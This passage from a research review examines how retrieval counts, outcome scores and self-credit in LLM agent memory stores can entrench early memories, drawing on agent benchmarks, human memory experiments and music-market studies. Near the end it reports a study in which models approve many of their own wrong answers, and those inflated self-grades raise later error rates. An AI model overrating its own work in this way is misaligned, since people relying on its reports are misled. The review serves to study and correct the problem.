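| LoCoMo, MemoryOS (F1) | 20.27 | 20.77 | 20.97 |
| GroupMem, Mem0 (% correct) | 20.79 | 20.31 | 22.14 |
| GroupMem, MemoryOS (% correct) | 35.72 | 34.66 | 38.27 |
| MemBench, Mem0 (% correct) | 79.17 | 81.26 | 82.54 |

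Simple counting improved the answers of all five systems on LoCoMo but made three of the five worse on GroupMem. The trained model improved all 15 combinations of system and benchmark, by 0.70 to 3.37 points. Most of these figures have no confidence interval. The table includes two of the LoCoMo gains from simple counting, and the one on MemoryOS could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues trained the model on LoCoMo data, so the other two benchmarks test it more fairly.

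Simple counting helps because, on LoCoMo, a conversation turn that keeps coming up for different questions often crowds out the turn with the answer. Orogat and Mansour, by contrast, treat frequent retrieval as a sign that a memory is valuable.

Hu and colleagues checked this by reversing the rule. They replayed 1,527 LoCoMo questions with BM25, a standard keyword search, and measured recall, the share of relevant turns that appeared among the ten results. Demoting frequently returned turns raised recall from 51.94% to 53.41%. The gain disappeared when they promoted those turns, with the strength adjusted so that scores moved by about the same amount on average as under demotion. It also disappeared when they shuffled the penalties among the turns, so the gain depended on which turns had the high counts. They show the size of these effects only in a chart, so the safe reading is that promotion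 brought no benefit.

This is the closest published test of a rule that favours often-retrieved memories, but it leaves out the feedback loop. AMIE counts the memories that the underlying system would have returned without any adjustment, so promoting a memory doesn't raise its count, whereas in a reinforcing store it would. The result suggests that how often a memory was retrieved in the past is a poor guide to its relevance on LoCoMo, but it can't show how large a memory's lead would grow if each retrieval reinforced it.

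In another test, Hu and colleagues set some of the retrieval counts by hand before each question. When they gave each irrelevant turn in the top ten a count of 32, recall rose to 57.29%. When they gave that count to the relevant turns instead, recall fell by 29.86 points, to about 22%. The store and the questions were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the retrieval counts. A count of one on the relevant turns lowered recall by 6.17 points, about three times the gain from a count of one on the irrelevant turns.

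A few early searches were enough to affect much later ones. In one test, Hu and colleagues built up counts from early questions about each conversation, froze them, and measured recall on the last quarter of the questions. Counts from the first three to seven questions per conversation raised recall by 1.30 points, and counts from all the earlier questions raised it by 3.24. The counts helped because AMIE uses them to demote memories. Under a reinforcing rule, the same few questions could favour whatever memories they happened to retrieve, and the effect could last just as long.

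As a rough measure of concentration in the replay, about 74% of the places in the top ten went to turns that earlier questions had already retrieved. With about 150 questions and 590 turns per conversation, random retrieval would give about 64%. LoCoMo therefore tests demotion in stores where a few memories don't dominate to begin with.

### When demotion backfires

Demotion penalises memories that are needed more than once. In the replay, simple counting gained 5.33 points on questions whose relevant turns had never come up before, when at least four of the ten results had come up before. It lost 2.89 points when the relevant turns had come up three to nine times and 4.16 points when they had come up ten times or more. The trained model also lost points in these two groups, 1.96 and 4.96 respectively, although the second group contained only 46 questions.

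A coding agent's most useful notes are often the ones it needs every day, such as the build command. A penalty based on a simple count of uses would lower these notes' scores a little further each time. The losses on GroupMem may also have occurred because its questions repeatedly depend on the same messages, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure how often they do.

The gain from demotion shrank as records got longer, from 1.48 points with single turns to 0.48 with pairs of turns and 0.04 with whole sessions, because demoting a long record hides its useful parts along with the rest. Codex keeps one use count for each session's record, so demotion based on that count would probably do little. Duplicates also reduced the gain. When Hu and colleagues added copies of each conversation's content amounting to ten times its volume, a gain of 1.2 points became a loss of 1.2, because the records competing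 with the evidence were now copies of it. An overly strong setting (λ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5) lowered recall by almost 20 points.

### Ranking memories by success

Outcome feedback avoids penalising useful memories because it looks at results instead of frequency. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a score called Memory Worth:

Memory Worth = successes / (successes + failures)

where the counts cover the tasks for which the agent retrieved the memory. A memory that the agent has never retrieved scores 0.5. Heavy use alone gives no advantage, because a memory retrieved for a thousand tasks, half of which failed, also scores 0.5.

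Simsek tested whether the Memory Worth score stays accurate when it influences retrieval. The simulation had 100 memories, each with a hidden usefulness between 0 and 1. Each of 10,000 tasks used eight memories, and the chance of success was their average usefulness plus some noise. With random retrieval, the correlation between the rankings by Memory Worth and by true usefulness was 0.890, where 1 means an identical order. When the software favoured memories with higher scores, the correlation was 0.895 to 0.899. Reserving some of the draws for random retrieval made little difference.

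Simsek concludes that the loop corrects itself, because a memory that is retrieved more often has more chances to fail. But the loop in this simulation was very weak, because the software drew memories with a softmax rule at a temperature of 3.0. In the usual form of that rule, a memory's chance of being retrieved is proportional to exp(score/temperature), so the best possible memory is at most exp(1/3), or about 1.4, times as likely to be retrieved as the worst.

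The real ratio was probably even closer to 1, because each memory shared its tasks with seven others, whose usefulness averaged about 0.5. Its Memory Worth would therefore settle near (its own usefulness + 3.5)/8. These values range only from 0.44 to 0.56, which makes the best memory about 1.04 times as likely to be retrieved as the worst. Even if Simsek's rule multiplies scores by 3.0 instead of dividing them by it, the ratio is only about 1.5. Retrieval was close to random in every version, which would also explain why reserving random draws changed so little.

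The correlation measures how accurate the scores are, so it gives only indirect evidence of how concentrated retrieval was. Rarely retrieved memories would have had unreliable scores, which would have lowered the correlation. Retrievals therefore probably stayed well spread, as one would expect from such a weak loop.

Simsek's last experiment used a stronger feedback loop. The store held 20 real sentences, and the search ranked them by 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × Memory Worth. One sentence, about Czechoslovakia, was correct for the first 100 tasks and outdated afterwards. Its Memory Worth fell from about 0.97 at task 100 to about 0.40 at task 500 and 0.17 at task 3,000. So a memory's high early score can fall even while that score helps decide whether the search returns it. The experiment was simple, however, because a task counted as a success if the retrieved sentences contained the right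 keywords, and no language model acted on them.

### How a success rate can still favour old memories

A long record of success slows the correction. If a memory has 100 successes when it becomes outdated, its Memory Worth falls to 0.40 only after 150 failures. With 1,000 successes, that takes 1,500 failures. The Czechoslovakia sentence had at most 100 tasks to build up a record, so its Memory Worth fell quickly.

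*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by moving a memory's value a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. If the fraction is one-tenth, nine failures in a row take a value from 1.0 to below 0.40, however long the memory's record is. But this also makes the value noisier, since a run of bad luck has the same effect as a real change.

The starting score can also hold new memories back. In Simsek's experiment with real sentences, the memories that were still correct ended with scores between 0.73 and 0.77, whereas a new memory would have started at 0.5. At equal similarity, it would rank 0.11 below an old memory at 0.77, and it would need a similarity 0.18 higher to make up the difference. When most tasks succeed, even a mediocre old memory builds up a higher score than a new one starts with. Simsek never added memories during a run, so the experiment couldn't reveal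 this effect. *CoEvo-Mem* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by starting each new memory at the average value of the memories the agent retrieved for the task that produced it.

MemRL provides better evidence that outcome feedback helps agents complete tasks. It shortlists memories by similarity, then ranks the shortlist by similarity and value combined. After ten rounds of coding, household, computer-operation and exam tasks, its average success rate was 77.2%, against 73.6% for the best competing method and 67.9% for ordinary similarity search. Giving similarity and value equal weight worked best. When value alone decided the ranking, performance became volatile because the agent retrieved memories that had worked before but didn't suit the current request.

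How much MemRL helps may depend on how similar the tasks are. MemRL was tested with agents that repeated the same tasks in every round, although it also beat the best rival by 2.8 points on new tasks. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, tested it on continuous streams of exam and coding problems. Its average scores were only slightly higher than those with no memory, at 48.65% against 48.24% with one model and 49.43% against 48.56% with another.

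Success also depends on how hard the task is. In another of Simsek's simulations, 30 very useful memories came up only in hard tasks, which had a base success rate of 28%, compared with 78% for easy ones. The correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness was −0.33, so the score tended to rank more useful memories lower. Comparing memories only within the hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14, still far below 0.89. A note about a deployment step that often fails could look harmful for the same reason, even if it prevented some failures.

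### Memories that always appear together

A success rate can't distinguish between two memories that the agent always retrieves together. Simsek paired a memory of usefulness 0.90 with one of 0.05, and both ended with a Memory Worth of about 0.49. With the real sentences, a general one about Python's list methods was repeatedly retrieved with one that explained how to reverse a list. Both ended at 0.77, although the general one didn't help with reversing lists.

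Simsek then let the useful memory appear without the useless one in some tasks. When this happened 10% of the time, the useful memory scored 0.496 and the useless one 0.490. Simsek reports a meaningful separation at 30% and above, but by the simulation's arithmetic the gap at 30% is only about 0.02. All of that gap comes from the useful memory's score rising. The useless memory's score doesn't fall, because it still appears only alongside the useful one. The agent would have to retrieve it without the useful one to learn that it doesn't help.

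Xu and colleagues offer a more direct solution with BEAM, a system that reruns each task once for every retrieved memory, leaving that memory out. Suppose the agent succeeds with both a useful and a useless memory, still succeeds without the useless one, and fails without the useful one. BEAM's formula gives the useful memory a target value of 1 and the useless one a neutral 0.5. Xu and colleagues also tried assigning credit with Hao and colleagues' simpler test, which compares using one memory with using none. This led to lower accuracy on all three benchmarks in that comparison.

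Leaving out one memory at a time misses the influence of duplicates. If two notes contain the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so neither looks necessary. If an agent has written several notes about leaving vendor X, the test could give this result for each of them, even if together they determined what the agent did.

In CoEvo-Mem, a language model estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software multiplies that estimate by the task's outcome. This requires no reruns, so it takes less computation than BEAM's method, but it relies on the model's judgment. The software also passes part of the credit or blame to related memories, though along time links it does so only from later memories to earlier ones. If a later note about replacing one of vendor X's components contributes to a success, the original aim could gain value even if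 the agent doesn't retrieve it. Ye and colleagues report gains of up to 7.5 points over the strongest rival on their seven benchmarks, but this is evidence for the system as a whole rather than for its way of sharing credit.

### Credit for words that appear in the answer

*MEMOIR* assigns credit by word overlap, without a success signal or a rerun. After each answer, the software calculates what share of a retrieved memory's words appear in the answer. It multiplies this share by 0.3 and by a discount for memories lower in the results, then adds the product to the memory's importance. Importance can't exceed 1, and ordinary use never lowers it. Raising a memory's importance from 0 to 1 roughly doubles its score for similarity.

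Under this rule, a memory that shapes an answer raises its own ranking. Suppose the agent retrieves the note "move the project off vendor X" while adding photo uploads, and replies that the new code will help "move the project off vendor X". All six of the note's words appear in the reply, so its word share is 100%, whether or not anyone still wants to leave the vendor. The note will then rank higher for the next request about storage, and the agent may mention it again. Short notes gain most easily, because a few repeated words make up a large share of them.

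*MEMOIR* adds a safeguard that credits memories only if the model assigned its own answer a high enough probability. This filters out low-probability answers, but the paper acknowledges that wrong answers with high probability still pass. On LoCoMo, crediting memories raised the share of relevant memories in the top five by 1.50 percentage points with the safeguard and 1.13 without it. The gain was 1.84 points when feedback came from the reference answers, which removes most of the scope for self-credit.

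Self-credit therefore seems to lower scores on this benchmark by well under a point. But LoCoMo's questions are mostly about facts, and a memory that holds the right fact usually shares words with the right answer. A question like whether a team should leave a supplier has no reference answer, so we can learn little about aims from these figures.

The paper also tests a form of credit that leaves out each memory to measure how much the answer depends on it. These credits correlated slightly better with finding the right evidence (0.49 against 0.45), but took ten times as long to compute. They still reward a memory for influencing the answer, while BEAM's credits reward a change in success. An aim that altered the design of the upload feature would therefore earn high credit even if the change was bad.

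### Exploration

*MEMOIR*'s bonus for rarely retrieved memories is

0.05 × √(ln(1 + t)/(1 + n))

where t is the number of questions so far and n is the number of times the agent has retrieved the memory. After 200 questions, a memory that the agent has never retrieved gets 0.115 and one that it has retrieved ten times gets 0.035.

These bonuses are small compared with the credit. A memory with a similarity of 0.8 and full importance gains 0.8 in credit, while the largest bonus is only about 0.15 even after 10,000 questions. The bonus can therefore lift a rarely retrieved memory above one with a slight lead, but not above an often retrieved memory that matches the request about as well.

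The ablation, which compares versions with and without the bonus, gives weak support for the bonus. Credit alone raised the share of relevant memories found by 0.42 points, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.96, so the true effect could be zero. Credit with the bonus raised it by 1.13 points (interval 0.21 to 2.05). The paper doesn't test whether the difference of 0.71 points could be due to chance.

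The paper also does not test the bonus without credit. The bonus may have broken a loop that credit had created, or it may have helped by bringing up a wider range of memories. Retrieval counts for each memory would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report them. Each conversation also had only about 190 questions, which leaves little time for lock-in to develop.

BEAM explores using Thompson sampling. For each memory, it draws a random value from the range that the evidence so far makes plausible, then picks the memories with the highest draws. A memory with little evidence has a wide range and sometimes gets one of the highest draws, while one with a long record gets a value close to its average. This is better suited to getting new memories retrieved than a small fixed bonus, because it accounts for how uncertain each estimate is. But the main ablations test other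 parts of BEAM, so they don't show how much the sampling contributes.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, apply exploration instead to when an agent retrieves, how much it retrieves, and when it merges or forgets memories. Their software learns these choices from success and failure. It could learn to search less often in some situations, but that alone wouldn't bring a neglected note to the top of the search results.

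### What each remedy costs

The table rates the evidence for each remedy by how directly a test isolated its effect. None of these studies measured whether early memories made up a smaller share of retrievals afterwards, so the table counts better retrieval or better answers as a benefit.

| Remedy | Evidence of benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demoting every returned memory | Good on LoCoMo, negative for most systems on GroupMem | Hides memories that the agent needs repeatedly |
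| Demoting memories that a trained model rejects | Consistent across 15 combinations, mostly without confidence intervals | About 87 milliseconds per search, plus training |
| Outcome feedback | Good in simulation, mixed on real tasks | Needs a reliable measure of success and can credit the wrong memory |
| Leaving out one memory at a time | Good on three benchmarks | One extra run of the task for each retrieved memory |
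| Exploration bonus | Suggestive | Gives places in the prompt to unproven memories |
| Decay | Depends on what decays | Can lose facts that matter only rarely |

The results on decay seem to conflict. Hu and colleagues found that demotion worked better when old counts faded at a suitable rate than when they accumulated forever. Repeatedly clearing all the counts did worse than keeping them. *MEMOIR*, by contrast, reports that when importance faded with age, the share of relevant memories found fell by 0.28 points overall, and by 5.92 points on questions that require combining facts from several places.

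AMIE's counts are penalties, so old memories become easier to find again as the counts fade, whereas *MEMOIR*'s importance is a reward, so fading makes old memories harder to find. In both studies, retrieval improved when memories with a long history remained easy to find. Part of an early memory's advantage may therefore be justified, at least in long conversations where an old remark can become relevant later. A software project whose decisions keep changing might give a different result.

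A designer can also retire outdated memories directly. *MEMOIR* has an optional step that looks for a newer memory contradicting an older one, asks a language model three differently worded questions about the pair, and retires the older memory if at least two answers agree. In a preliminary test, this step retired 24 memories and prevented 68 of 82 retrievals of outdated ones, with almost no change in the share of relevant memories found. It works only if the store contains the contradiction. The software can retire an old aim of leaving vendor X if the agent records a decision to stay, but if the team just loses interest in leaving, there may be no newer note to replace it.

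## Evidence from human memory and from popularity rankings

Psychologists have studied how recalling something affects later recall for about a century, and sociologists have tested how visible popularity affects what people choose next. Both fields have run the kind of controlled comparisons that research on agents still lacks. The research on human memory also inspired the rule used in MemoryBank, SuperLocalMemory and NMAFC, which strengthen a memory when it is retrieved, as recall does in people.

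### Recall as practice

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down what they remembered of the other, with no feedback. The table shows how much they recalled on a final test, which different students took after different delays.

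| Delay before final test | Passage they reread | Passage they practised recalling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

A second experiment, with 180 students, varied the number of tests. After a week, students who had studied a passage in one period and then taken three recall tests remembered 61% of it. Those who had studied it in four periods without taking a test remembered 40%, although they had read it about 14 times, compared with three or four times for the first group.

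Most of that benefit came with the first test. Students who studied three times and took one test remembered 56%, and the five-point gap between one test and three could be due to chance. The extra tests also replaced study periods, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Still, the pattern looks more like SuperLocalMemory's logarithm, under which each access adds less than the one before, than like NMAFC's compounding rule.

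These experiments are weak grounds for making software strengthen a memory each time it is retrieved. Students who reread the passage saw all of it again but remembered less in the long run than those who recalled it, so the benefit came from having to produce the text from memory. An agent's search copies the stored text into the prompt unchanged, which is closer to rereading, and the stored text doesn't fade when it goes unused. Software that increases a note's strength on retrieval imitates the result of human recall without the process that causes it, so the rule needs some other justification.

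### What recall does to rival memories

Recalling one thing can also make related things harder to recall. In *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) gave 36 students eight categories with six words each, in pairs such as "Fruit Orange". The students then practised half the words in half the categories, three times each, by completing cues such as "Fruit Or". After 20 minutes of unrelated work, they tried to recall all the words.

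The students recalled 73.6% of the practised words, 48.4% of the words in categories they hadn't practised, and 37.5% of the unpractised words in practised categories. Practising "orange" had made "banana" harder to recall than if they had practised no fruit. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting.

Recall of the unpractised words fell by 28% in categories of common words and 15% in categories of rare words. Simple competition between words doesn't explain this difference. Suppose a word's chance of coming to mind is its own strength divided by the total strength of all the words linked to the same cue, which is also how the urn model treats an agent's memories at g = 1. Practising one word then raises the total and lowers every other word's chance. Since practice had helped both kinds of category to a similar degree, both should have lost about the same proportion. Anderson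 and colleagues take the difference as a sign that recall suppresses competitors, especially those that come to mind most easily.

Most agent designs copy the strengthening but not the suppression. In MemoryBank, strengthening one memory doesn't make the others harder to retrieve, because the search ignores strength. Where a count does affect ranking, other memories still lose places, because the search returns a fixed number of results. The students' practice raised their total recall. Averaged over practised and unpractised words, they recalled about 56% in the practised categories, against 48% in the others. By contrast, a search that returns five notes returns five whatever the counts are, so each place the vendor X note gains is one that another note loses.

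Logan's system comes closest to the human pattern because it also demotes the notes it nearly returned, whether they are wrong answers or newer notes that correct the one it did return.

Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) found that retrieval-induced forgetting can last a week, but that it disappears if people see the unpractised items again from time to time during practice. This supports exploration in agents, but only by analogy. Seeing an item again directly renews a person's memory of it, whereas a neglected note that an agent retrieves once may still have a much lower use count than other notes.

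### Past use as a forecast of need

The best argument for rewarding retrieval is that a memory's past use helps predict whether it will be needed again. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, Anderson and Schooler (1991) used *New York Times* headlines, parents' speech to children and email to study how well past encounters with something predict that a person will need to remember it again. A reader who sees "Reagan" in a headline needs to remember who Reagan is, so each appearance of the name counts as a need for that memory.

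According to the summary in *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*, the chance of meeting a word again in the headlines and the speech rose linearly with the number of earlier encounters. It fell as a power of the time since the last encounter, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Human memory performance follows the same two patterns, and Anderson and Schooler argue that memory works this way because it is adapted to these patterns in the environment. This approach, called the rational analysis of memory, assumes that keeping and retrieving memories uses resources. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* explains that if this used no resources, a mind could keep every memory equally available.

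The argument clearly applies to coding agents. If an agent needed the build command on 20 of the last 30 days, it will probably need it tomorrow, and a ranking that ignores this wastes information. But an agent's constraints differ from a person's. It can easily store another note, but its prompt has room for only a limited number. The analysis therefore supports using past need to rank memories more than using it to delete them, whereas MemoryBank and SuperLocalMemory use strength mostly to control deletion.

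ACT-R, a widely used computer model of human thinking, turns the forecast into a formula. It adds up all the past uses of a memory and lets each one fade separately:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + ... + tₙ^(−d))

where B is the memory's base-level activation, each t is the time since one of its n uses, and d is usually 0.5. Suppose the agent used the vendor X note ten times ten weeks ago and never since, and used the storage-wrapper note yesterday and two days before that. With time in days, each old use contributes 1/√70, or 0.12. The table compares the sum inside the logarithm with two simpler measures.

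| Measure | Vendor X note | Storage-wrapper note |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R sum | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| Recency in *Generative Agents* | 0.0002 | 0.89 |
| Use count without decay | 10 | 2 |

ACT-R gives the two notes fairly similar scores. The recency refresh gives almost no weight to the vendor X note's ten uses, while the plain count gives that note five times the other's score. If the data on headlines apply to an agent's work, recency and frequency both help predict which notes it will need, and each of these last two rules uses only one of them.

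### Spacing and crowded cues

The timing of past uses matters too. People remember material for longer if they spread their practice over several days instead of doing it all at once. Pavlik and Anderson write in *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect* that ACT-R originally had no mechanism to produce this effect, and they replaced its fixed decay rate with one that varies from one practice trial to the next.

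MemoryBank's rule also ignores spacing, so ten recalls add the same strength whether they come in one afternoon or over ten weeks. An agent that spent its second day debugging uploads could give the vendor X note as much strength as months of regular use would. NMAFC's retrievals also compound regardless of spacing. OpenClaw partly accounts for spacing, since a tenth of its promotion score depends on whether a note recurs over several days.

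ACT-R has another feature that would slow an early aim down. It weakens a cue as more memories become linked to it, a number called the cue's fan. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, give the formula for the strength of the link between a cue and a memory:

strength = S − ln(fan)

where S is the maximum strength. If an agent writes ten notes about leaving vendor X, the link from the supplier's name to each of them falls by ln 10, or 2.3. Cosine similarity has no such term. The original note matches a request about vendor X just as well when the store holds a hundred similar notes, and several of them may fill the results together.

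Language models show some interference of this kind among facts in their input. Cao and colleagues gave models lists of facts that placed people in locations, then asked whether certain pairs had been on the list. As more facts shared a person or a location, the models still recognised nearly all the true pairs but accepted more false ones. An agent that retrieves many similar notes about one supplier might therefore confuse their details, but the search would still return them.

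### When the forecast measures itself

Rational analysis depends on a measure of need that the memory system doesn't influence, which a reinforcing store may not provide. "Reagan" appeared in newspaper headlines because of events, regardless of what any one reader remembered, so counting its appearances measured how often readers needed the memory. In a reinforcing store, a note's retrieval count partly reflects the agent's own ranking.

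Designers could remove that influence by counting only retrievals that would have happened without the bonus, as Hu and colleagues' AMIE does. The count would still include irrelevant matches.

Hu and colleagues also found no benefit from promoting often-returned memories on the LoCoMo benchmark, which seems to contradict the headline data. The difference may be that benchmark writers have reason to avoid asking the same thing twice, whereas a developer runs the same build every day. A team could check its own case by marking which notes each task actually needed and testing whether past need predicted later need.

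### The same songs in eight worlds

A count of real preferences can also mislead, because early luck affects which options people try. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured this effect by running several copies of the same music market. On its website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

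In each of two experiments, about 1,400 participants saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were split at random among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, and saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The first experiment displayed the songs in random positions, and the second listed them by number of downloads.

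In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009), visible counts made success more unequal. The Gini coefficient was between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds of the first experiment, where songs appeared in random positions. In the second experiment, which used a sorted list, it was between 0.45 and 0.56, compared with 0.19 among participants who saw no counts. Sorting also raised the chance that a participant listened to the current number one from about 20% to almost 50%, while the chance for a song of middling popularity fell from 7% to 5%.

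The sorted worlds averaged about 0.50. The urn model gives a similar value, 0.49, for 48 equally good songs at g = 1, though this may be a coincidence. The actual songs weren't equally good, so some of the inequality would have existed without any feedback.

Success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. The variation was about 50% greater with sorting than without, although the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group without counts. They found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Someone who saw only one world could not have told which hits owed their place to luck.

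The site in these experiments counted downloads, a fairly strict measure of use, since a song that people tried and disliked gained nothing. This is closer to Codex's count of citations than to a count of search hits, yet early luck still had a large effect. Counting every play would presumably have filtered out even less.

### Giving the wrong songs a lead

All the songs started at the same time, whereas an agent's first notes can collect uses before later notes exist. A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), is closer to that situation. Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' true popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits, and let 12,207 participants choose among them. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run.

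This fits the urn model at g = 1, where a lead can in practice last against a slightly better rival but not against a much better one. It suggests that the vendor X note would keep an undeserved lead longest when the alternatives are only somewhat more useful, which is also when a developer would be least likely to notice.

Trying more songs seems to reduce the effect of luck. Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with 2,930 mostly older participants, who listened to about seven songs each in the worlds with visible counts, twice as many as before. Success was about as unequal as in the earlier sorted worlds but appeared more predictable. The researchers suspect that wider listening kept appealing songs from going unnoticed. The evidence is weak because this experiment had only two worlds with counts and its participants also had different tastes. If the explanation is right, an agent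 that retrieves ten notes per search instead of five would be more likely to find neglected notes, but its prompt would be longer.

The market data may also contain a measure of quality that popularity distorts less. MIT News reports that researchers at the MIT Media Laboratory reanalysed the original experiment and found what they consider a clear quantitative indicator of quality. The share of listens that end in a download could be such a measure. In the second experiment, this share was 40% with visible counts and 38% without, so the counts had much more influence on which songs people tried than on whether they downloaded them. In the third, it was 19% with visible counts and 14% without, though this gap may arise partly because people who follow the counts hear better songs.

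An agent could similarly score each note by dividing the number of times it cited the note by the number of times it retrieved it. A note with one citation in forty retrievals would score 2.5%, and each further retrieval without a citation would lower the score. The agent would still have to retrieve a new note several times before its score was informative.

### From a crowd to a single agent

Online recommender systems have the same feedback, since they learn from choices that their earlier suggestions influenced. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses this feedback mathematically for recommenders built on transformers, the type of network behind language models. These systems take a user's past choices and generate the next item to show. The paper concludes that small differences in how often items occur in the data can produce disproportionately large differences in exposure.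 It also predicts that if platforms keep retraining on choices shaped by their own suggestions, recommendations will concentrate on fewer items and rarely chosen items will disappear first.

Part of this effect doesn't require many users. According to the paper, the model can also exaggerate patterns within one user's history, giving recurring items more than their proportional influence. The paper extends its argument to agents that repeatedly act on retrieved information and their own earlier outputs. But these results are theoretical and concern simplified recommenders, and an agent that only adds notes to a store doesn't retrain its model. The results give a reason to look for the effect in agents, but no estimate of its size.

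An agent's use count is poorer evidence of quality than a song's download count because it doesn't come from a crowd. The download count combined the tastes of hundreds of people, so it depended partly on quality as well as luck. An agent's count combines earlier choices by the same software and usually the same model, and those choices can share the same mistake. A crowd also includes people with unusual tastes who may try an unpopular song. In an agent's store, only varied tasks or deliberate exploration can give rarely used memories a similar chance.

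An agent's task also limits the effect of popularity. The participants could choose any of the 48 songs and had little to go on except names and counts, whereas some notes are more relevant than others to a request to add photo uploads. The song results therefore probably overstate the effect of early luck in an agent with varied work. The agent's designer can also shrink the bonus or set it to zero, but nobody can do that with people's interest in what others like.

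An agent's loop could be stronger than the market's in one respect, because a model that reads a note also writes new ones that may resemble it, whereas downloading a song doesn't change it or create similar songs. To measure this effect, researchers would need a design like the eight worlds, with several copies of an agent that start with the same store, receive the same requests and write their own notes. A clean test of reinforcement requires giving every copy the same new notes, which would leave this effect out.

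## Whether a retrieved memory changes what the agent does

Frequent retrieval matters only if the model acts on what it reads. Researchers have tested this by changing the contents of an agent's memory store, or how the software labels them, and comparing the agent's work. Some of these agents also store their own answers, so a memory can gain influence through new records that resemble it, even if the software doesn't count its uses or mark it as recent after each use.

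### Following past examples

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents whose memories are examples of earlier tasks and what the agent did in each. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks on a network. Before each task, the software retrieves one to four examples whose inputs resemble the new task's.

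The more an example's task resembled the new task, the more the agent's output resembled the example's output. The researchers call this experience-following, and they show it in charts of running averages without giving a correlation coefficient. By itself, the pattern is weak evidence that the example influenced the agent, because two nearly identical tasks have similar right answers whether or not the agent reads the example.

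Changing the examples gives better evidence of whether retrieved memories affect what an agent does. When the researchers added noise to the driving agent's starting examples, its performance dropped within 500 tasks, even though the agent stored nothing new. They also gave each agent 100 to 180 starting examples and compared rules for adding more.

| Rule for storing new examples | Health records (% correct) | Driving (% successful) | Network attacks (% correct) |
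|---|---|---|---|
| Store none | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store all | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Store those a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Store those that agree with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, and performed best by a wide margin when they stored only good examples. The network agent's results hardly changed, so the influence of memory depends on the task. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, though GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on the driving task.

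The driving agent started with correct examples but mixed its own mistakes in with them by storing everything. A rule that favoured early memories would probably have helped it.

Xiong and colleagues also tested deleting examples that the agent had rarely retrieved in the last 200 to 300 tasks. With good examples only, this cut the health-records store from 1,012 examples to 302 and left accuracy at 39.0%. The driving agent did as well as before, while the network agent lost 1.5 points. Deleting examples that had led to poor results raised accuracy for all three agents, to 67.7% for the network agent. But when the results were judged by a language model rather than checked against known answers, the same rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

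In another test, the researchers sorted the tasks into three groups and gave the agents one group after another. The agents performed about as well as they did when the tasks were mixed, so examples from the first group did little to hurt later performance. This is probably because similarity search seldom returns examples of a different kind of task.

### Grades that the agent gives itself

Without known answers, an agent can ask its own model to grade its work. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that store these grades with their memories. A memory's bias is

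b = r − U

where r is the model's grade and U is the true result, which the researchers checked afterwards. An "Echo Gap" exists if wrong memories get grades that are too high on average, and if the most overrated of them also get reused more.

The models did overrate their mistakes. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. When the software ranks memories by grade, a higher grade almost automatically makes a memory more likely to be reused. Under the softmax rule that Simsek used, but with a temperature of 0.5, raising a wrong memory's grade from 0 to 1 multiplies its odds of being chosen over any other memory by 7.4.

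Grades can also affect the agent's answers when the search doesn't use them, because the model may rely more on an approved memory. In the main experiment, an agent answered 1,534 questions by writing database queries. For each question, the software retrieved the four most similar past attempts and displayed their grades. The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of those attempts was a mistake that had been approved, and 61% when all of them were. The error rate rose among simple, moderate and challenging questions alike. Some of the rise may still come from the difficulty of the questions, since one that resembles past failures is probably hard for the same reason.

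The proposed correction, LUCID, is a cleaner test because it changes only the grades. It lowers the grade of a query that fails to run, gives different results on identical runs, returns nothing, or filters on a name that isn't in the question. About 90% of the memories it flagged were wrong. Accuracy averaged 56.9% over two runs with LUCID, 54.0% with the original grades and 52.4% with no memory. The gain over the original grades was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. A label can therefore change what a model does with a memory even if the search returns that memory just as often. This matters for designs like H-MEM, which shows the model a weight based on the user's approval.

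The evidence that errors compound is weaker. Asadolahi and colleagues use a model in which the share of approved memories that are wrong is

0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e))

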